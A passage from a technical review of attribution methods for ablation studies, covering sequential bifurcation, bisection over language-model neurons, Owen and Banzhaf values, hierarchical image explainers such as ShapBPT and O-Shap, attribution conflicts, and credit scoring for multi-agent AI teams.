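Even with mirror runs, sequential bifurcation misses factors that matter only through their interactions. Components b and c of the four-component model, taken by themselves, are an example. Ablating either one does damage of 1, but ablating both does none. Ablating b therefore increases the damage by 1 when c is intact and reduces it by 1 when c is ablated, so its main effect is zero, and the same holds for c. The pair has an effect of 0 with or without mirror runs, so sequential bifurcation drops it at the first test. The heredity assumption rules out such pairs.

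Draguljić, Dean and colleagues write in *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions* that the heredity assumption fails "quite frequently" in practice. They cite industrial experiments, including one at Jaguar on starting cars in the cold and one at the chemical company Lubrizol on friction in motor oil. Backup heads in language models are a similar case if researchers judge each head by its effect in the intact model, because these heads stay dormant until other heads are ablated.

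Draguljić and colleagues prefer to look for interactions between groups from the first round. With ten groups, there are 45 pair interactions as well as ten group effects, so estimating them all separately takes at least 56 runs, compared with 11 for the group effects alone. Even then, the interaction between two groups is a sum whose terms can cancel, as the merging identity implies, and the first round cannot separate out interactions between members of the same group.

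### Bisection in language models

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested a method closely related to sequential bifurcation on language models. The components were single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads (a channel is one of the numbers in a head's output). Oskin ranked them by their signed contribution to the logit of the predicted token. The aim was to find the smallest k for which zeroing the top k components, at the position where the model makes the prediction, changes the predicted token.

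Bisection is the quick way to find k. It tries half the list, then a shorter or longer portion depending on whether the prediction changed. This works only if a prediction, once changed, stays changed as more components are removed. Sequential bifurcation relies on a similar regularity, since its assumptions imply that y(j) never falls as j grows. Oskin tried every k to check whether predictions stayed changed. The percentages in the table refer to the predictions that changed for at least one k.

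| Model | Predictions that changed for some k | Stayed changed for all larger k | Bisection found the smallest k | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model, built like GPT-2 small | 25 of 39 | 72% | 84% | 4 |
| The same design with a sigmoid activation function | 37 of 38 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 31 of 33 | 84% | 94% | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 of 32 | 83% | 90% | 25 |

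Bisection was wrong for about 9 of the 122 predictions, and its answer was always too large. Suppose that removing the top 3 of 16 components changes the prediction, removing between 4 and 9 restores it, and removing 10 or more changes it again. Bisection tries 8, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so it searches only larger numbers and settles on 10 instead of 3. It always stops at a point where one more removal changes the prediction, but that may not be the first such point.

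The signs of the contributions were known here, so the failure has a different cause from the one in the eight-factor example. A contribution describes what a component does in the intact model, but the component may receive different inputs and behave differently once those ranked above it are removed. Oskin attributes the restored predictions to this kind of compensation. In the first model, removing top-ranked components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions.

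For 14 of the 39 predictions in that model, no value of k changed the prediction, although the ranked components accounted for 90 percent of the net contribution to the logit. A search that only checked whether the prediction changed would have dropped all the ranked components at its first test. The reverse experiment, in which Oskin kept a set of components and zeroed the rest, also gave irregular results. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping four sets of increasing size preserved 12, 12, 0 and 38 percent of the predictions.

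These errors hardly affect the median size of the sets, so bisection may be good enough for describing a typical prediction, but it is less suitable for explaining a particular one. Oskin therefore tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the prediction changes. In the first model, the ranked list has a median of 53 components and the smallest k has a median of 13, so a typical scan takes about 13 ablations, compared with about 6 for bisection.

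## Owen values and trees of image regions

Sequential bifurcation stops splitting a group once the group has no effect, whereas the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, gives every component a score. The Owen value saves measurements by keeping all the other groups whole while scoring the components of one group. Its best-known use in machine learning is explaining image classifiers, where the components are pixels and the groups are regions of the picture.

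### Orders in which groups arrive together

Like the Shapley value, the Owen value averages what a player adds over orders of arrival, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) defines these orders by shuffling the groups and then shuffling the members inside each group.

Bax gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle that is worth nothing until it is complete. In a puzzle of 100 pieces, each piece comes last in 1/100 of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/100 of the total. Suppose one person first assembles a region of 90 pieces and another assembles a region of 10. Each region now comes last half the time and is credited with half the total. A piece in the large region gets 1/180 of the total and a piece in the small region gets 1/20, although every piece is equally necessary to complete the puzzle.

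For ablations, suppose there are m units and component i belongs to a unit G with g members. Then

Owen value of i = Σ Σ [r!(m − r − 1)!/m!] · [s!(g − s − 1)!/g!] · [e(R ∪ S ∪ {i}) − e(R ∪ S)].

The first sum runs over every collection R of units other than G, where r is the number of units in R. The second runs over every subset S of G that excludes i, where s is the size of S. The first weight is the probability that exactly the units in R arrive before G, and the second is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Dimensions of Power* as applying the Shapley value in two stages, between groups and within them.

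The formula is easier to read in terms of interactions. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, works out the case in which a value appears only once every member of a set T has arrived. Each group that T touches is equally likely to complete the set, and within that group each member of T is equally likely to be the one who does. It follows that

Owen value of i = Σ I(T) / (p · q), summed over all sets T that contain i,

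where p is the number of units that T touches and q is the number of T's members in i's own unit. The Owen value therefore splits each interaction equally among the groups it touches, and then splits each group's share equally among the members involved.

In the four-component model, with a and b grouped and c and d on their own, the shares are as follows.

| Interaction | Size | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
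| Solo effects | 1 each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ac | +2 | 1 | | 1 | |
| bc | −2 | | −1 | −1 | |
| ab | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | | |
| abd | +6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | | 3 |
| **Owen value** | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Shapley value** | 9 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows differ only because of the three-way interaction, which the Shapley value splits into three shares of 2. Both values split an interaction between two components equally, whether the components are in the same unit or in different ones. So if a component's Owen value differs from its Shapley value, some interaction must involve three or more components.

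Component d benefits here from being outside the group. Wiese's slides put the general lesson as a piece of advice to players, that breaking off pays. (For a negative interaction it costs.) Other groupings of the same model move the credit elsewhere:

| Components grouped | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| a and b | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| a and c | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
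| a and d | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| b and d | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

A researcher looking for the most important component would choose d under the first grouping and a under the other three. Grouping a with c changes nothing, because no interaction contains both of them and a third component.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) generalises the Owen value using a second way to get the same numbers. This method starts with what each part of a group would earn in the coarse game if the rest of the group stayed intact. Alone, a would earn 2 and b would earn 0, and together they earn 4. These three numbers form a small game between a and b, and its Shapley values are 3 and 1. The members' scores therefore always add up to the whole group's score in the coarse game.

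### Going down a tree

Groups can contain smaller groups. Owen sketched how to handle this in 1977, and Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989) defined a value for any number of levels. The definition uses the same shuffling, starting with the largest groups, then the subgroups inside each, and so on down to the single players.

SHAP, a widely used software library for explaining predictions, includes a tool called PartitionExplainer that computes this nested value for a model's inputs. It needs a tree that divides the inputs into groups and subgroups. Applied to the four-component model, with a tree that first separates {a, b} from {c, d}, the calculation goes like this:

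1. Measure the effect of ablating nothing, which is 0, and of ablating everything, which is 9. The tree has 9 to distribute.
2. Ablate {a, b} alone, for an effect of 1, and {c, d} alone, for an effect of 2. If {a, b} goes first it adds 1, and if it goes second it adds 9 − 2 = 7, so it gets the average, 4. In the same way, {c, d} gets the average of 2 and 8, which is 5.
3. Split {a, b} with c and d intact. Ablating a, b or both has an effect of 1, so a and b get 0.5 each.
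4. Split {a, b} again with c and d already ablated. Now a adds 3 if it goes before b and 8 if it goes after, while b adds −1 or 4. They get 5.5 and 1.5. Averaging with the previous step gives 3 for a and 1 for b.
5. Split {c, d} twice in the same way. With a and b intact, c and d get 1 each. With a and b ablated, c gets 1 and d gets 7. The averages are 1 and 4.

The scores are the same as with only a and b grouped, since no interaction contains both c and d. The calculation used 12 of the 16 possible measurements, leaving out the joint ablations of a and c, a and d, b and c, and b and d. Two of these would have shown directly that c interacts with a and with b. If ablating a and c together had an effect of 40 instead of 4, the four scores would not change.

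The user has to choose the tree. SHAP's documentation suggests grouping correlated inputs, so that the group's credit does not depend on how the model reacts when only some of them are masked. But correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. Miroshnikov and colleagues constructed seven variables in three independent groups and clustered them using two measures. A measure based on mutual information, which picks up any kind of statistical dependence, recovered the three groups. Correlation produced six groups, five of which contained a single variable.

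### What it costs and what it leaves out

With one level of groups, the Owen value uses only combinations in which at most one group is partly ablated and every other group is entirely intact or entirely ablated. In GPT-2 small, with the 12 heads of each layer as a group, there are 4,094 ways to ablate part of a layer and 2,048 ways to choose which of the other 11 layers to ablate. Since any of the 12 layers can be the partly ablated one, this gives about 100 million combinations, a tiny fraction of the 2^144 possible combinations of heads. Testing each one on 1,000 prompts would still take about 100 billion runs of the model.

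A tree in which every group splits into two is much cheaper. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, count the measurements for a balanced tree of depth d by noting that each additional level on top quadruples the work below it and adds two measurements:

a(d) = 4 · a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0.

The solution is ⅔ · (4^d − 1). The formula printed in the paper is one level short. A tree of depth d has n = 2^d inputs, so the count is ⅔ · (n² − 1), plus the two measurements with nothing and everything masked. This is the quadratic scaling that SHAP's documentation gives for PartitionExplainer. A balanced tree over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require measuring about 15,000 combinations, not many more than the 10,296 needed to ablate every pair.

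Grouping limits which combinations of components the calculation can test. If layers are the groups, it never ablates two heads from different layers while leaving everything else intact. That excludes 9,504 of the 10,296 pairs of heads, including every pair that could work in series. A binary tree over 128 components ablates even fewer pairs on their own, only the 64 of 8,128 that are joined at the lowest level of the tree. Interactions between other pairs still affect the scores, but only through measurements in which at least one of the two components is switched on or off as part of a larger block.

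Even a quadratic number of evaluations is too many for images. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 inputs, and going all the way down a balanced tree would take about 1.7 billion evaluations. Programs therefore limit the number of evaluations. According to Rashid and colleagues, they keep splitting the region with the highest total score, using two evaluations per split, until they reach the limit. Every pixel in an unsplit region gets an equal share of the region's score.

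Splitting the regions with the highest totals first carries the same risk as group screening, because a region whose halves cancel has a total of zero and is split last. If the budget runs out before then, all its pixels get a score of zero.

### ShapBPT: a tree that follows the picture

PartitionExplainer usually builds its tree for an image by cutting the picture in half across its longer side, then cutting each half again, down to single pixels. The cuts don't depend on the image's content, so an object in the middle of the picture ends up in several branches.

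ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, builds its tree from the bottom up. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions for which

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

of the merged region is smallest. The colour term keeps each region uniform, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. The classifier plays no part in building the tree. Once the tree exists, ShapBPT goes down it in the same way as PartitionExplainer, so a comparison between the two is mostly a comparison between trees.

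Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments on images. In four, they explained classifiers of everyday photographs, one of which was an artificial linear model. In the other three, they explained an object detector, a model that recognises features of faces, and a system that detects damaged hazelnuts. The baselines included the tree of rectangles, LIME (a method that scores the regions of one fixed segmentation) and several methods based on gradients, such as Grad-CAM. ShapBPT, the rectangles and LIME were each run with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations.

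One kind of measure was the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the area inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area covered by either. The other kind tracked the model's output as pixels were added or removed in order of their scores. On average across the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the rectangles on both kinds of measure. In one of the exceptions, the rectangles did slightly better for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, when pixels were added.

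Twenty graduate students also ranked four explanations for each of four images by how helpful they were.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME are not. The students judged which picture looked most helpful, and had no way to know which one described the classifier correctly.

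The cleanest test of the tree's influence used only 100 images. Rashid and colleagues kept the same classifier and a budget of 100 evaluations, and removed one term at a time from the merging rule. Without the colour term, the best overlap at any cut-off fell by 24.4 percent, and the average overlap across all cut-offs fell by 12.6 percent. Without the perimeter term, they fell by 3.8 and 2.7 percent. Only the tree changed, so it caused all of these differences.

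But a tree can change both how the Owen value divides credit and how soon a limited search reaches the pixels that matter. The experiment with the linear model helps separate these effects. That model outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so it has no interactions, and any tree would give the correct scores if the search ran to the end. ShapBPT still beat the rectangles at every budget. This can only be because its search reached the important pixels sooner, and Rashid and colleagues describe their tree as an accelerator.

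For the real classifiers, nobody knows how much of the gap comes from speed. Rashid and colleagues did not run both trees to the end on any of them, which would hardly have been feasible at the level of pixels. A test on images divided into a few dozen patches would be feasible, and would show how much the finished Owen values differ when only the tree changes.

The overlap scores also favour ShapBPT for a reason unrelated to the classifier. Its tree follows colour boundaries, so its maps have object-shaped edges, like the outlines they are judged against. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on only part of an object, or on something near it. The scores based on adding and removing pixels avoid this problem because they depend on the model's output.

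### O-Shap: consistency between levels

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, agree that the tree matters but argue that it must do more than match the picture well. They require a "positive T-property": if the model recognises something in a small region, it must also recognise it in every larger region that contains the small one. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog from a rectangle that contains only the dog's face, but not from the next larger rectangle, which adds a lot of clutter. According to Zhou and colleagues, such contradictions make the scores misleading, and neither rectangles nor SLIC, a common method that groups pixels by colour and position, rules them out.

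O-Shap therefore uses the classifier to build the tree. It first finds edges in the image and treats each enclosed area as a region. For each region, it masks the rest of the image and records the classifier's score. It then merges neighbouring regions with similar scores and repeats the process until one region covers the whole image, usually after four or five levels.

Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that these trees have the T-property, but it assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores. Interactions can break this assumption. In the four-component model, for instance, a rule that merges units with similar scores could merge b and c, whose equal effects cancel. If two image regions behaved this way, each would count as positive but the region containing both would not. The proof also requires the regions being merged to have similar scores, which is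 harder to achieve near the top of the tree, where the object has to merge with its background.

It is also unclear why using the Owen value should require the T-property. The formula works for any grouping, and the scores always add up to the total. A tree without the property may give a less readable explanation, but the larger rectangle in the dog example correctly shows that clutter can make the classifier miss the dog.

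Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on five image datasets and one tabular census dataset. The most detailed scores are for ResNet50 on photographs with outlined objects. The table compares O-Shap with ungrouped SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. Higher values are better for every measure except time.

| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
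| Pointing game (attribution on the target) | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Agreement with bounding boxes | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| F1 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| AUC | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.573 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap clearly leads in overlap with the outline but clearly trails in agreement with bounding boxes. The other differences in quality are small. Occlusion, RISE and two gradient-based methods scored lower than O-Shap on all five quality measures.

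This table does not test the main claim because it omits the rectangle and SLIC trees. Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap with those two trees only through heatmaps of six images. O-Shap's heatmaps look tidier, but no score measures how much of its advantage comes from the tree.

The baseline called SHAP is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues attribute its running time to the exponential complexity of exact Shapley values, and report that it rises from 1.64 seconds for 32 × 32 pixel images to 4.19 seconds for 256 × 256. An exact calculation would require 2^1024 combinations even at the smaller size, so both times must come from an approximation. O-Shap's times are also too short for it to have descended all the way to single pixels, so part of the difference between the two methods may reflect where each one stopped.

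ShapBPT gives better evidence than O-Shap that the choice of tree matters when model evaluations are limited, because it compares trees quantitatively and keeps the rest of the method fixed. O-Shap adds the idea of using the model's responses to form the groups. This would be easier to apply to attention heads than grouping by colour, but grouping components by their separate effects ignores the interactions that an ablation study would be meant to find.

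### An approximation or a different question

Rashid and colleagues call the Owen value an approximation of the Shapley value, and for most of their paper they call their scores Shapley values. They note in their appendix that the two are not equal. Unlike a good approximation, the Owen value does not get closer to the Shapley value with more computation. In the four-component model, d has an Owen value of 4 and a Shapley value of 3 even after every relevant combination has been measured.

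A component's Owen value can differ from its Shapley value by as much as the Shapley value itself. Wiese analyses a game with three interchangeable players, two of whom form a group. One version of it translates into three attention heads, where ablating any one head has no effect and ablating two or three has an effect of 1. Each head has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the first two heads form a group, their Owen values are ½ each and the third head's is 0. The third head is ablated either before both of the others, when losing one head does no harm, or after both, when the damage has already happened. A researcher who read these Owen values as estimates of Shapley values would conclude that the third head is irrelevant, although it is interchangeable with the other two.

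Naudot and colleagues note that, in general, the Owen value does not satisfy symmetry, the rule that players who contribute equally in every situation must get equal scores. They also warn that changing the partition changes the game, so scores for groups from different partitions are not directly comparable. The table of groupings above shows why the same caution is needed for single components.

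Supporters of the Owen value see the missing combinations as an advantage. Naudot and colleagues describe the Owen value as leaving out coalitions that would never form in practice. This is often reasonable for inputs. If two columns of a table always rise and fall together, a row in which only one of them has changed is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for that row may not mean much. Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for neighbouring pixels.

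The argument is weaker for the internal components of a model. All the heads in a layer are active in a normal run, so no ablation occurs naturally. Removing a whole layer probably takes the model further from its normal operation than removing one head, yet an Owen value with layers as groups relies heavily on removing whole layers. Someone who prefers it to the Shapley value needs a reason to think that the members of each group act as a unit.

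The Owen value is best treated as a different measure from the Shapley value. It gives the credit a component deserves if the other groups can only be present or absent as wholes. It also closely approximates the Shapley value when interactions among three or more components are small, and equals it when there are none. But whether these interactions are small is usually unknown, and measuring them takes the large amount of computation that the tree was meant to avoid.

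A brief literature search found no study that computes Owen values for the heads, layers or neurons of a language model, but the search was too limited to show that none exists. Related work applies the method to other kinds of players. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses it on a transformer's inputs, first scoring past electricity load as one group and then dividing the score among seven days. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) divides the score of an event in a changing network among the event's features. *Agents that Matter* (2026) scores whole agents in systems where several work together.

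Choosing the tree is harder than doing the computation, because attention heads have no counterpart to the colours and edges that suggest how to divide a picture. Testing the 15,000 combinations for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 15 million runs, about one and a half times as many as ablating every pair of heads, so the amount of computation does not explain the gap for small models.

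## Group scores that disagree with members' scores

The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's score in the coarse game, but their Shapley values often don't. In the four-component model, a and b have Shapley values of 3.5 and 1.5, which sum to 5, while the merged unit {a, b} has a Shapley value of 4. Zheng and colleagues call such a difference an attribution conflict. They want to know which groups make sensible units, since there is no theory for deciding whether an explanation should score tokens or words, pixels or image regions, or single Go stones or patterns of stones.

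### Where the conflict comes from

A grouping has an attribution conflict if the Shapley value of at least one group in the coarse game differs from the sum of its members' Shapley values in the original game. Suppose an interaction involves k members of a group and q components outside it. Before the merge, the members together get k/(k + q) of the interaction. After the merge, they count as one unit and get 1/(1 + q). These shares are equal if k = 1 or q = 0, so only an interaction between at least two members and at least one outside component can cause a conflict. In the four-component model, the only such interaction is the +6 among a, b and d. Together, a and b get two thirds of it as separate components but half as the group {a, b}.

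An example from Chen and colleagues gives a reason to prefer the coarse score. A loan applicant has 40 late payments, all more than three months overdue. A lender could record them as 0 short delays and 40 long ones, or as 40 delays in total, 40 of them long. The model's prediction is the same either way, and a third feature is enough to push the predicted risk of default close to 1. With the first way of recording, the two late-payment features have Shapley values of 0 and ½. With the second, any one of the three features is enough, so each gets ⅓ and the late-payment features together get ⅔. In the coarse game, the late-payment group gets ½ whichever way the same delays are recorded.

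### A score for acting together

Zheng and colleagues propose another score for a group S, which counts only the interactions that include the whole group:

coalition score of S = Σ I(T) · |S| / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain every member of S.

The table shows how much {a, b} gets from each interaction under the three methods.

| Interaction | Size | Sum of members' Shapley values | Coarse game | Coalition score |
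|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effects of a and b | 1 each | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ab | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ac | +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bc | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| abd | +6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **4** | **3** |

Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the first total and the last comes from interactions that include some of the group's members but not all. Here these are the two solo effects plus ac and bc, which together contribute 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. This explains the gap between 5 and 3, but they present it as the explanation of attribution conflict, which by their own definition is the gap between 5 and 4. That gap comes from an interaction that includes both a and b. If abd were the only interaction in the model and there were no solo effects, the gap in their theorem would be zero, yet the members' Shapley values would sum to 4 and the merged unit would get 3.

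The coalition score also doesn't measure a group's importance. If ablating either of two components does damage of 1 and the two never interact, their coalition score is 0, even though ablating both does damage of 2. Adding an inert component to any group reduces its coalition score to 0, because no interaction includes the inert member. Zheng and colleagues list this as a desirable property, which makes sense because the score is meant to measure whether the members act together.

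The interactions also depend on how a model's output is divided. Zheng and colleagues divide it into AND interactions, which need every member, as in "raining cats and dogs", and OR interactions, which need only one, as when a review calls a film "boring and disappointing". Many divisions reproduce the output exactly, and Zheng and colleagues look for the one that minimizes the sum of the interactions' absolute sizes.

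Coalition scores depend on how effects are divided between AND and OR interactions, although Shapley values do not. The calculation above treats every effect in the four-component model as an OR interaction. Ablating a, b or both does damage of 1 when c and d are intact, so the two solo effects and the −1 between a and b could equally be treated as a single AND interaction of +1. This shortens the list, lowers the sum of absolute sizes from 15 to 13, and raises the coalition score of {a, b} from 3 to 5.

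### Three measures of faithfulness

Zheng and colleagues call a group faithful if the model mostly uses its members together. They measure this in three ways:

- R(i) looks at one member's Shapley value. One part of it is an equal share of the coalition score, and the rest comes from interactions that leave out some of the group. R(i) is the size of the first part divided by the sum of both sizes.
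- R′(i) makes a similar comparison but adds up the absolute sizes of the interactions, so that opposite signs can't cancel.
- Q(S) does the same for the whole group. It divides the absolute credit from interactions that include all of S by the absolute credit S gets from every interaction that touches it.

With the original list of interactions, R is 0.43 for a and 1 for b. The value for b is perfect only because its solo effect of 1 and its share of the interaction with c happen to cancel. R′ is 0.56 for each component and Q is 0.56 for the pair, so the measures based on absolute sizes are safer.

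But a high Q does not mean that a merge is harmless. In this model, {a, b} has the highest Q of any group of two or more components, yet it is also the merge that makes c look independent of everything else. Q measures how often a group's members act together, which is little evidence of whether they interact in the same way with components outside the group.

### Words, image regions and Go stones

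In the clearest test, Zheng and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce 20 known functions, each a weighted sum of products of binary inputs. They knew which inputs belonged together, so they could check the measures against the right answer.

| Type of group | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in interactions that include the whole group | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
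| Some interactions include the whole group, others only part | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Only in interactions that include part of the group | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The measures separate the three types well. This is expected if the networks learned the functions, because the types are defined by the interactions that the measures count.

For language, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and LLaMA to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They chose ten words in each sentence as inputs and compared natural phrases with arbitrary groups. "Mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large. The natural phrase scored higher, as expected, but 0.425 is much closer to the scores of the mixed groups in the first experiment than to those of the unfaithful ones, and it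 is unclear how low Q must be for a group to count as unfaithful.

The image experiments used the networks VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on handwritten digits and small photographs. Zheng and colleagues again chose ten regions by hand. Three regions that covered a horse's head scored high, while random sets of regions scored low. As with the sentences, the researchers present only individual examples, not averages over many inputs, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how often it agrees with human groupings.

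The Go experiment used KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. KataGo played 40 moves against itself, and professional players then picked five white and five black stones to analyse. The other stones stayed on the board as a fixed background. The output was the network's estimate of White's advantage, corrected for the number of stones of each colour. Candidate groups came either from shapes that the professionals recognised or from the strongest interactions in the network.

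Five expert players compared the results with their own understanding of the game, and some of the network's groups did not match human intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network has absorbed regularities from far more games than a person can study, and report that the experts learned something from the patterns. That is possible, but nobody tested whether the unfamiliar patterns help anyone play better, and an error in the analysis could also produce unfamiliar patterns.

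These experiments on realistic models all used only ten inputs, because finding the interactions requires testing every combination of inputs. The faithfulness measures therefore can't be used to choose groups among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The heads would first have to be combined into about ten units, and the measures were supposed to help decide how to do that.

### The Banzhaf value

Some conflicts disappear with a different score. The Banzhaf value of a component is the average damage from ablating it, taken over every subset of the other components with equal weight. In terms of interactions:

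Banzhaf value of i = Σ I(T) / 2^(|T| − 1), summed over all sets T that contain i.

If two components merge, the Banzhaf value of the new unit equals the sum of their old values. Before the merge, if an interaction among t components includes both of them, each gets 1/2^(t − 1) of it, for a total of 1/2^(t − 2). After the merge, the interaction involves t − 1 units, so the new unit also gets 1/2^(t − 2). An interaction that includes only one of the two still involves the same number of units, so the share doesn't change.

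In the four-component model, the Banzhaf values of a and b are 3 and 1, and the group {a, b} has a value of 4. Merging a and b can also change the other components' scores. It raises d from 2.5 to 4, because the three-way interaction becomes a pairwise one and d gets half of it instead of a quarter.

This is why merging preserves the members' total score for pairs but not for larger groups. In a single interaction among t components, three members have a combined score of 3/2^(t − 1), but merging all three produces a unit with a score of 4/2^(t − 1). Merging them in two steps preserves the total of the pair being merged at each step, but the first merge changes the third member's score before the second.

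However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total effect. In the four-component model they add up to 7.5, although ablating everything causes damage of 9. After a and b merge, they happen to add up to 9. Dividing the scores by their sum would fix the total but bring back the conflict between group and member scores. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the example of a vote that passes only if all n players agree. Each player has a normalised Banzhaf score of 1/n, and k players who merge get a joint score of 1/(n − k + 1). If two of three players merge, they get ½ instead of ⅔, the same loss as with the Shapley value.

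*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) considers probabilistic values, which average a player's contributions using fixed probabilities for the possible sets of other players. Among these, only the Shapley value always adds up to the total, and only the Banzhaf value always gives two merged players the sum of their separate scores, so no probabilistic value has both properties. The paper suggests that the Banzhaf property may be more useful when interactions can't sensibly be credited to individuals. An ablation study that reports what fraction of a behaviour each component explains needs scores that add up to the total.

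### How much the choice of score matters in practice

*Agents that Matter* compares four scores on teams with few enough AI agents to test every combination. Each team had four or five workers based on GPT-5.4. In two of the four ways of organising the team, an additional agent, the orchestrator, assigned the work. The tasks involved crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, online research and programming.

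The simplest score was leave-one-out, the effect of changing one agent in an otherwise intact team. The others were the Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value, under which agents can create value jointly only if they are connected in the team's communication network. The study removed agents, had a language model predict the effect of removing them, replaced their underlying model, or improved their prompts.

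The average rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley scores, across tasks and team structures, ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the intervention. It was 0.82 when agents were actually removed. The average correlations among the Shapley, Owen and Myerson scores ranged from 0.76 to 1. With five agents, swapping two adjacent agents in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.82 typically means that a few agents changed places.

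The largest disagreements came from redundancy. In the office tasks, two workers had the same role, so removing one barely affected the full team. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, and its correlation with the Shapley ranking fell to 0.5 for workers who did not communicate and 0.1 for workers who communicated without an orchestrator. Shapley values also reflect smaller teams, where the same workers were useful.

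The comparison is a weak test of grouping. Without an orchestrator, the Owen value was equal to the Shapley value by construction. With an orchestrator, one group contained only the orchestrator and the other contained all the workers. A simple case shows why this grouping often changes the scores more than the ranking. If a team succeeds whenever it has its orchestrator and at least one of five workers, the Shapley values are 5/6 for the orchestrator and 1/30 for each worker, while the Owen values are 1/2 and 1/10. The orchestrator still ranks first, but its score drops from 25 times each worker's score to 5 times. Rankings did sometimes change, and in one setting with an orchestrator the correlation between Owen and Shapley values was only 0.36.

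These differences had little effect on decisions. The researchers changed agents in the order of each ranking and averaged the team's success rate over the number of agents changed. Leave-one-out did worse than the Shapley value by 0.004 on average and by 0.04 at most, compared with a typical result of 0.38. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The choice of intervention and team structure mattered far more, with results between 0.26 and 0.49 on the same tasks.

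So leave-one-out may be good enough for choosing which agent to improve, but it is less suitable for finding out how a system works. It performed worst on the office team with duplicate workers, and a language model with backup heads resembles that team.

### Groups based on the model's own interactions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to choose groups that don't interact with each other. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, developed a search for such groups among a model's inputs. It works as follows:

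1. Take one input and test whether it interacts with all the remaining inputs as a block. In ablation terms, compare the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, treat the input as independent. Otherwise, split the block in half and test each half, continuing down to single inputs.
3. Add the inputs found this way to the group, then test the enlarged group against what is left. Repeat until nothing more joins, and start again with the next unused input.

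The number of tests grows roughly as n log n for n inputs. Each group's score is its joint effect, which needs only one more measurement. Since no interaction crosses a group boundary, this score equals both the group's Shapley value in the coarse game and the sum of its members' Shapley values. For the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with all inputs changing from 0 to 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair {x₂, x₃}, which shows that these two inputs have an effect only together.

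But the search relies on group tests, so cancellation can make it return the wrong groups. In the four-component model, a search that starts with component a eventually puts all four components in one group. A search that starts with component c tests it against {a, b, d}. The joint effect is 9, which equals the sum of the separate effects, 1 and 8, so c appears independent and the search returns {c} and {a, b, d}. Sivill and Flach draw new random inputs for each test, which makes exact cancellation less likely to recur. An ablation study that averages over one fixed set of texts would not have that protection.

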